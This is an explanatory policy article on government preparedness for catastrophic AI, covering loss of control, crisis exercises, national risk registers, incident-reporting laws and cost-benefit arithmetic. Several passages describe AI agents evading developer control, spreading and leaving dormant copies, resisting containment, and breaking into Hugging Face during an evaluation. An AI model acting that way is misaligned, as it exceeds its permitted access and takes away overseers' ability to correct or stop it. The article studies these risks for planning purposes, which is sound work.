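# Should governments plan in advance for catastrophic AI scenarios?

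## What does worst-case planning for AI mean?

Worst-case planning means deciding, before a disaster, what a government will do if one of the most harmful plausible scenarios happens. Governments do it routinely for wars, floods and pandemics. Whether and how far they should do it for disasters involving artificial intelligence became a policy question in the 2020s. The scenarios range from a cyberattack that cuts off a region's water and power to the end of human civilisation. To prepare, governments could do anything from commissioning a desk study to banning the building of certain AI systems.

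Planning for an AI disaster that never comes will look like a waste of money and attention, but a minister who waits for the disaster may find it is too late to start planning. Loss of control is one important case in which the warning and the disaster could arrive together. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), people would recognise that they had lost control of an AI system only once containing it was difficult or impossible. The UN (2026) reported a wider version of the problem from its scientific panel on AI, which is that policymakers need evidence but may have missed the chance to use it by the time it is clear.

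*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Experts also disagree about how likely the most extreme outcomes are, with some considering them implausible and others thinking human extinction a real possibility. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, add a political reason for delay. The country that prepares bears the costs now, while the benefits are spread across the world and future generations, and there is no past disaster of this kind to learn from.

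The argument for worst-case planning is older than today's AI. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that societies neglect disasters of low or unknown probability and enormous harm, and that cost-benefit analysis could help them respond. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned against both panic and neglect, and proposed a rule for deciding when to plan around the worst outcome. AI was not the main subject of either book. AI entered official disaster planning gradually. In December 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and "emerging technologies". Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has since published the first assessment. In 2023 governments meeting at Bletchley Park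 in England commissioned the review that Bengio chairs.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so legislators need a fixed definition. SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, bases its definition on the computing power used in training. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later retraining by the developer.

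An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, anyone can download. This matters for emergency planning because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models relatively easily.

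Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of a major national disaster or worse. Laws set their own thresholds, and some, like California's, are low enough that a bad factory explosion could do as much harm. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control.

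Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, though here too definitions vary. The 2022 US statute, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers only extinction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also counts the lasting disempowerment of humanity, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats catastrophic and existential risks as a single category. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship in which everyone survives would fall outside the US definition but arguably within the one that includes disempowerment.

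Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. The definition deliberately excludes malfunctions that operators can recover from, such as a chatbot threatening a user or an agent ignoring an instruction until someone stops it. Loss of control would require three things at once: a system able to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. People who think the danger is remote may doubt any one of these.

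### How bad, and what kind of disaster

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI disasters by severity and type. The three tiers of severity are national, global catastrophic and existential. A national disaster cripples essential systems in one country. A global catastrophe, in the words of the US statute, would "significantly harm or set back human civilization". An existential disaster would end civilization or permanently end its prospects.

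The tiers matter because they may require different government capabilities. In a pilot exercise, the team looked for capabilities that existential scenarios required and global catastrophes did not. It found only one group, the means of containing an AI system by cutting off its computing power, its deployment, the model itself or the infrastructure it depends on. The team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, so this result is more an illustration of the method than a finding.

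The same researchers divide scenarios by type into loss of control, AI-aided biological attack, AI-aided cyberattack and concentration of power. Exercises and workshops have produced a worked example of each.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis games about loss of control at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

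The biological example comes from a later report in the same series, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Its ten exercises involved 119 participants and a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus led to a global pandemic, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals use "FlowGPT", a fictional frontier model with government backing, to mount cyberattacks at scale. Officials can put pressure on its developer, but they lose that leverage when an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safety constraints appears.

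Concentration of power differs from the other catastrophic scenarios because the AI may work exactly as its owner intends. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a 2025 workshop that the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. In the workshop's "Hyperpower" scenario, a single actor controls the world's only superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and the danger is global tyranny. An emergency power that would help against a runaway system could make this scenario worse, because that actor might be a government.

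The classes overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The incident raised questions of both cybersecurity and control. In the Los Angeles game, too, the advisers first saw a cyberattack and only later a loss of control. A plan that starts from the type of disaster may therefore be hard to use in the first hours, when officials do not yet know which type they face.

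### Five levels of commitment

"Planning" covers a wide range of government activity, which can be divided into five levels. Each level requires more of a government and the companies it regulates than the one before.

1. Assess the risk. The US statute of 2022 requires a report every ten years with expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty, including threats of very low likelihood. The Canadian workshop is a smaller example.

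2. Build the ability to respond. This means people, equipment and working relationships that officials could use in many emergencies. Participants in the pandemic exercises gave their highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Britain tests its general response abilities through a National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered 23 of them, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

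3. Write and rehearse plans. The same US statute tells officials to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal operational plans, including what to do if several layers of critical infrastructure go down for a long period. The FlowGPT sessions show what a rehearsal looks like.

4. Grant legal powers with triggers. A trigger is the condition that activates a plan or power. Suppose an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials might then need a right of access to the cloud companies and a shutdown power, meaning legal authority to order that an AI system be slowed, suspended or switched off. The AI Kill Switch Act, as its name suggests, belongs at this level.

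5. Restrict development in advance. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend preventing anyone from building AI of roughly human-level ability or beyond until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the global risk tolerable.

Whether governments should plan for AI catastrophe depends on the level of planning. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but it still supports assessment, concluding that governments should keep monitoring the abilities that could lead to them and keep funding research. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* likewise makes a case for readiness that applies whether one is bullish or bearish about the technology. Ross Gruetzemacher treats loss of control as an urgent concern, yet in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) he prefers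 hardening infrastructure to slowing AI development, because he thinks hardening is politically achievable now.

So people who disagree about the odds of a catastrophe can still agree on the less burdensome levels of planning, and people who share the same fears can disagree about restrictions. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these levels as one. An opponent of restrictions may resist even a risk assessment as the first step towards a ban, while a supporter may present a ban as ordinary prudence, like a flood plan. Both are mistaken, because evidence that justifies one level may not justify another. If the disaster never comes, a study will have cost some salaries, while a restriction will have deprived people of whatever they would have done with the technology.

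The levels depend on one another, though. The power to shut down an AI system is of little use to an agency that cannot tell which computers are running it. A rehearsal may expose gaps, but filling them still requires funding.

### Preventing, responding and recovering

Prevention aims to stop a disaster from happening, response limits it once it has begun, and recovery restores what it has damaged. For the engineered virus, prevention might mean keeping dangerous abilities out of AI models, response would mean detecting and containing the outbreak, and recovery would mean getting hospitals, trade and schools running again. Restricting AI development is a form of prevention, while emergency plans mostly concern response and recovery. A government can write these plans without slowing AI.

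For loss of control, Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. Neutralisation has to come before anyone relaxes the containment, because the system might have left dormant copies that could restart when the networks come back. In his most severe class of incident, leaders would shut down power supplies to contain the system, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent an existential outcome. Recovery then has to repair the damage from both the response and the attack.

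Gruetzemacher argues that resilience, a society's general ability to absorb and recover from shocks, affects leaders' decisions, because they are more likely to order a necessary blackout if they know the country can survive it. He also infers from the definition of loss of control that a response plan can help when control is very costly to regain, but only work done beforehand can help when regaining it is impossible. Some of that work could move a scenario from "impossible" to "very costly", for instance by giving people physical shutdown controls over energy infrastructure that no software can override. It is an open question whether such controls would hold against a system much cleverer than their designers.

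### Fixing the response, or fixing who decides

A prescription is a response that a plan, rule or law fixes in advance. A plan can instead name a decision-maker, with the authority and staff to act, and leave the response to that person's judgment at the time.

Gruetzemacher would use both automatic and deliberate responses, for different emergencies. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting faster than humans can supervise them, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. In these cases speed matters more than deliberation, because breaking the connection ends the problem. For an AI system that actively resists containment, he proposes deliberate steps that an authorised official escalates, because such a system adapts and could prepare for a response it knew to be automatic.

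The Los Angeles game shows the danger of prescribing too much. Players who suspected that China was responsible wanted to mobilise against it, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They judged the two courses incompatible. A rule that committed the government to either one before it knew who was responsible could have been disastrous. Smith and colleagues also record steps that players favoured whoever was to blame, including hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps are much better candidates for prescription.

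An if-then commitment falls between the two approaches. It is a promise or rule that a stated protective measure will follow if a stated danger sign appears. It settles who will act and how, without predicting when. Action can still stall if people dispute whether the sign has appeared. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a simpler first step, which is to choose a lead institution for each class of crisis now and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. They judge this roughly budget-neutral.

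Even a plan that specifies only who will make decisions must also define when that person takes over. This proved hard in RAND's European sessions, where one of the issues that dominated discussion was when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis.

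## What have governments already planned for?

Britain, the United States, China and the European Union have all addressed AI emergencies in writing. Most of this work is at the first three levels of commitment: risk assessments, general response abilities and outline plans. Binding legal duties fall mainly on companies, which must assess their models and report incidents. Officials have written much less about what they themselves would do in an emergency.

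### Britain's risk register

Britain has an unusually explicit method for deciding which disasters deserve a plan. Its classified National Security Risk Assessment covers the most serious risks to the country. The public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July and contains 95 entries, each the responsibility of a lead government department.

The department begins by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. In the scenario for river flooding, a large urban area is under water for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for longer. Using a severe version of every risk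 keeps the comparison fair, since officials might otherwise compare the worst case of one risk with the best case of another.

The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and outside experts challenge the result. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 0.2% over the period, and a 5 means more than 25%. The impact score reflects seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and the loss of essential services. The scores help officials decide how to plan for each risk, according to an older Cabinet Office description of the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The gravest risks are likely to need plans of their own. For the others, officials can prepare for the consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts or mass casualties.

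Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment excludes any risk more than two years away or with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Both figures appear in the older Cabinet Office document, but the time limit has since changed. The 2026 guide uses two years only for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. An even earlier version of the method, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, set the minimum likelihood at 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is the same annual rate. It is unclear whether this minimum still applies, because the 2026 guide describes the scoring without mentioning one.

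Even if the floor still applies, it probably isn't what keeps AI out of the register. An event at the floor has a 0.005% chance of happening within five years, one-fortieth of the upper limit of the register's lowest likelihood band. Mengesha and colleagues cite forecasts that put extreme AI risks well above the floor. The older method had other filters that would be harder for an AI disaster to pass. Officials could set a risk aside because they lacked the evidence to assess it. For malicious threats, they looked for credible evidence that potential attackers had both the intent and the capability to act. Loss of control is hard to classify under this method because a system that works to evade its operators is not much like an accident, but there may be no human attacker whose intentions an intelligence agency could report.

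### Why a "chronic" risk gets no emergency plan

The larger obstacle is how the British government classifies AI. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis (2025) said the register covers "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur within two to five years. "Chronic" risks are long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The 2026 guide classifies AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

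The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which was first published in July 2025 and includes 26 of them. The *Analysis* uses workshops and scenarios about the future instead of probability scores, on the grounds that scores work less well for slow, systemic problems. This is a sensible way to study what AI might do to employment over twenty years, but it doesn't produce a reasonable worst-case scenario or a place on the risk matrix, which are what prompt a department to write an emergency plan.

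The AI chapter focuses on frontier models. It discusses biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and the use of AI to design biological weapons, but it has no loss-of-control scenario. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include one. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department kept a separate AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. British officials have therefore reached the first level of commitment for loss of control, but outside the main system for turning assessments into plans.

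The omission matters less for disasters in which AI makes a familiar emergency worse. Departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could affect the acute events they are responsible for. The 2026 register also has new entries for cyberattacks on water systems and data infrastructure, and for a general "digital resilience failure". If an AI-aided attack blacked out the country, officials could use their existing plans for a national power outage to help them look after people and restart the grid. Those plans would be less useful for finding and containing the AI system that caused the blackout.

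The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that a review is considering using several scenarios for each risk rather than one, with changes from 2027. Relying on one scenario can mislead planners, as Britain found when Covid-19 arrived after it had based its pandemic worst case on influenza.

### What Britain added in 2026

The National Capabilities Assessment, which belongs to the second level, measures how ready the government is for the reasonable worst cases in its planning assumptions. In 2026 a dedicated team challenged (or "red-teamed") its findings for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only active British route to preparing for sudden AI disasters, because the register treats AI as a chronic risk. They also point out that nobody is responsible for working out which capabilities such a disaster would require across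 departments. Until someone does this and adds an AI scenario to the planning assumptions, the assessment can test readiness for such a disaster only indirectly.

In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five ways the world might look by the end of the decade, including "Slow Burn" and "Take-off". Mengesha and colleagues criticise it for exploring possible worlds without setting out what the government would need to be able to do in them. They also compared the five worlds with their library of AI disasters and judged that every disaster could happen in at least two of them, though most fitted "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". If the government takes its five worlds seriously, it cannot easily dismiss these disasters as too far-fetched to plan for.

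The break-in at Hugging Face brought the question to Parliament. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 12 October the minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The announcement was a start on the third level, but Narayan told Parliament that the government was still "developing our plans" for what to do when agents cause serious harm. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, are helping to write those plans.

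The accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), says a separate plan is needed because an incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. The same package included second-level work that was further along. In two pilot programmes, government teams had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 software vulnerabilities in 18 departments, and ministers were extending the effort. They were also considering how to cover AI loss of control in a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

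Britain has emergency powers, the fourth level, but they were not designed for AI. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords report, explains that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make temporary regulations in the most serious emergencies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers chose not to use the Act and relied instead on public health law and a new act. So a general power is weak evidence that ministers would use it in an AI crisis.

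### The United States

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the ten-yearly report described earlier and assigns the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Act has a thirty-year horizon, whereas the longest in Britain's register is five years. It would therefore cover an AI disaster that British officials might set aside as too distant.

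RAND carried out the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024) examines AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It concludes that the overall risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade.

The Act also covers the third level. The strategy it adds to federal operational plans must cover civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and officials must test it in a national exercise. The strategy is meant to work whatever the cause, so it is useful for the aftermath of an AI disaster, but it does not settle who would deal with an AI system that was still causing harm.

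The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, deals with AI incidents more directly. It recommends adding AI to the standards, playbooks and equipment that cyber incident teams already use, and encourages sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. These steps belong to the second and third levels, and the plan treats AI incidents mainly as a cybersecurity problem. In a crisis like the one in RAND's Los Angeles game, the steps would help the technicians examining the attack, but the president's advisers would still have to decide whether to isolate data centres or ask China for help.

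An older American exercise shows how such plans can become outdated. In the 2000s, federal officials drew up fifteen National Planning Scenarios and used them to list the abilities the country needed. According to Mengesha and colleagues, twelve of the fifteen concerned terrorism, and the scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed. A government that wrote AI scenarios in 2026 and didn't update them could repeat the mistake much faster, because AI is changing so quickly.

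### China

China, unlike Britain, has included AI in its national emergency plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" beside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues take the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The listing does show that the authorities expect AI emergencies worse than ordinary software failures, but it falls far short of a detailed response plan.

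The detail comes from TC260, a national standards committee, which issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. These borrow the four stages of China's Emergency Response Law, which officials already apply to natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies:

1. Prevention and preparedness. Companies invest in emergency measures before anything happens.
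2. Monitoring and early warning. They watch continuously for trouble, preferably with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of their models.
3. Response and rescue. They act quickly to deal with the emergency.
4. Recovery and reconstruction. They assess how well they responded.

The guidelines sort incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, into ten categories and four degrees of severity. This is third-level planning, but it is mostly guidance for companies.

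China's binding rules apply earlier. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment restricts release, not development, and covers matters such as socialist values, discrimination and reliability. A separate TC260 framework lists loss of control and weapons of mass destruction as dangers, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and ordinary security. They want regulators to legally require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to adopt frontier safety policies, which are if-then commitments to apply stated protections once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

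A smaller episode in early 2026 showed that Chinese authorities could act quickly on a warning. Companies and local governments had rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators, worried about data security, restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. Stopping a hostile system on private computers, some of them abroad, would be much harder, because in this case the state had direct authority over the organisations involved and the agent was not trying to evade anyone.

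### Laws that make companies report

Most of the new legal duties concern information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as defined earlier. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is nearly identical in many places but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. In Europe, developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under these rules a developer has from one day to about two weeks to report a grave incident.

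| Rule | Starting date | Time allowed for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 1 January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; other limits for other harms |

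The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One of them, Article 73, applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on how people use the AI. Mengesha and colleagues date this duty from 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

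The other duty matters more for catastrophic scenarios. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (The Next Web, 2026). The postponement for high-risk systems does not cover these models.

The Code of Practice also requires developers to sort models into tiers of risk according to what the models can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has. Developers must estimate when their models might pass the highest tier already reached. Unlike an incident report, which comes after the event, such an estimate could help emergency planners decide which preparations to finish first.

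These laws contain triggers, but they create duties for companies rather than powers for officials. When a model crosses a danger threshold in its developer's framework, the developer applies the safeguards it chose in advance. Developers can also revise these choices. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that the problem required collective action. Zhang and colleagues see the change as a reason to write such commitments into binding law.

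### From a report to a response

An incident report helps only if the official who receives it can act on it. As Mengesha and colleagues argue, the reporting laws assume there is an authority that can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but they do not create one. In the pilot exercise described earlier, the team judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the thirteen rated abilities during a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required twelve of the thirteen, with no substitute for any of them. The exact count is more doubtful than the general point that an agency able to trace a runaway system may be unable to stop it without authority over the computers it runs on.

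The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in exposed a more basic weakness in governments' ability to investigate AI incidents. Members of the US Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions and a deadline. The Next Web reported that by early September they had received a partial answer, without the logs that would let outsiders check what the agents had done. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents, was still in committee. European officials had a legal right to a report, but a company's account can't replace an investigation by people who can examine the evidence themselves.

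These laws also leave a gap for open-weight models, because they rely on the developer to notice and report incidents. A developer can monitor a model on its own servers but may never learn what a downloaded copy has done on someone else's. The first sign could be a failure at a power company, whose engineers would have no particular reason to suspect AI.

California's shortest reporting deadline is 24 hours. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's automatic alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company could therefore meet California's deadline and still report nearly a day after its engineers decided to pause the activity. If the pause failed, officials reading the report would still have to find out where the system was running and who could order it switched off.

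## Is a small chance of catastrophe worth paying to reduce?

A British official can score a risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, but the score doesn't tell a minister how much to spend on it. Economists approach that question through expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, so that a 1% chance of losing $100 counts as a loss of $1. For a catastrophe, the calculation has four steps:

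1. Estimate the chance of the catastrophe over some period if the government does nothing.
2. Estimate how many people it would kill.
3. Estimate how far a proposed measure would lower the chance, and multiply that cut by the number of deaths. This gives the deaths the measure would prevent on average.
4. Multiply by the value the government places on preventing one death, and compare the result with the cost of the measure.

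The value in the fourth step, which American agencies call the value of a statistical life, reflects what people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, not the price of any particular person. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Agencies estimate such figures mainly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies routinely use $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

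A catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States would cause about 330 million deaths. A measure that lowered the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, would prevent 330,000 deaths on average, which is worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million per death prevented. A measure that lowered the chance by one in a million would prevent 330 deaths on average and be worth $3.3 billion. Either measure would most probably make no difference, and its whole value comes from the small chance that it saves everyone.

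| Chance of catastrophe without the measure | Share of that chance the measure removes | Cut in the chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.1 percentage points | $3.3 trillion |
| 0.1% | All of it | 0.1 percentage points | $3.3 trillion |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | $3.3 billion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | $3.3 billion |

As the table shows, how much a government should pay for a measure depends on how much the measure reduces the risk, so a large risk does not by itself justify a large budget. The same percentage-point reduction is worth the same amount whether the risk starts at 10% or 0.1%. A larger risk matters because there is more of it to remove.

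The same arithmetic shows how much a measure would have to lower the chance of catastrophe to justify its cost. An office that cost $100 million would have to lower it by about 3 in 100 million, and a restriction that cost the economy $300 billion by about 1 in 11,000. The cheaper levels of commitment can therefore be justified by much smaller reductions in risk, although a risk assessment lowers the risk only if officials act on it.

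The multiplication becomes unreliable for large reductions in risk. At $10 million each, 330 million lives come to $3.3 quadrillion, which nobody could pay because it is more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. People's choices about small risks are a reasonable guide to what they would pay for another small reduction, but a poor one to what a nation would pay to escape certain death.

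### What a package of measures would be worth

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to the United States. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Its risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent and constant over time, the combined chance is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

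Against these risks they propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

- The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
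- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year, as if the government paid the whole cost now and received the whole benefit in ten years, reduces this to $646 billion.

The package's benefit therefore exceeds its cost even under assumptions chosen to make that difficult. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

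Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefits from an assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. The 17% risk only makes that cut look plausible and isn't used in the calculation. The size of the cut is a judgement. They suggest that, in a vast set of possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but on their cautious assumptions the package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true cut were below about 0.06 points.

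The result is also weaker evidence for AI spending than the package's title might suggest, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemised. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if one part of it is a waste. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending alone would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000.

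Shulman and Thornley deliberately base their case on benefits to people who are alive now. Many advocates of reducing existential risk argue instead that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using that argument in government. Many people do not accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And a government that did accept it would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, which voters would not tolerate for long. By contrast, about 80% of the years of American life that the package saves would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion.

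They also argue that little safety would be lost. The most promising measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. The main exception is something like a refuge for rebuilding civilisation, which would save few people now alive. For refuges, they would count what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

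### How much of national income?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks more broadly what share of its income a country should devote to reducing existential risk from AI. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk. After about ten years, either AI kills everyone or people go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. Jones assumes that AI will be developed, and examines the trade-off between growth and risk in separate work.

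The best level of spending satisfies a short equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, and δ is the risk of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million, v is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its income on mitigation.

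The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Devoting one whole year's GDP to the problem would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones varies the assumptions one at a time:

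| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main assumptions at random from wide ranges, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the remaining third it was almost always zero. Spending nothing is optimal when the risk is very small, when most of it is impossible to remove, or when money does little to remove it. For example, optimal spending falls to zero if the baseline assumes a risk of 0.1% and nothing else changes.

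The average of 8.1% deserves less weight than the pattern in the results. Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from AI, so Jones treats every value from 0% to 99% as equally likely. That is a fair way to represent ignorance, but a different range would have given a different average. The more robust finding is that large sums are easy to justify if spending works even moderately well against a risk near 1%, but the right amount quickly falls to nothing if spending hardly works.

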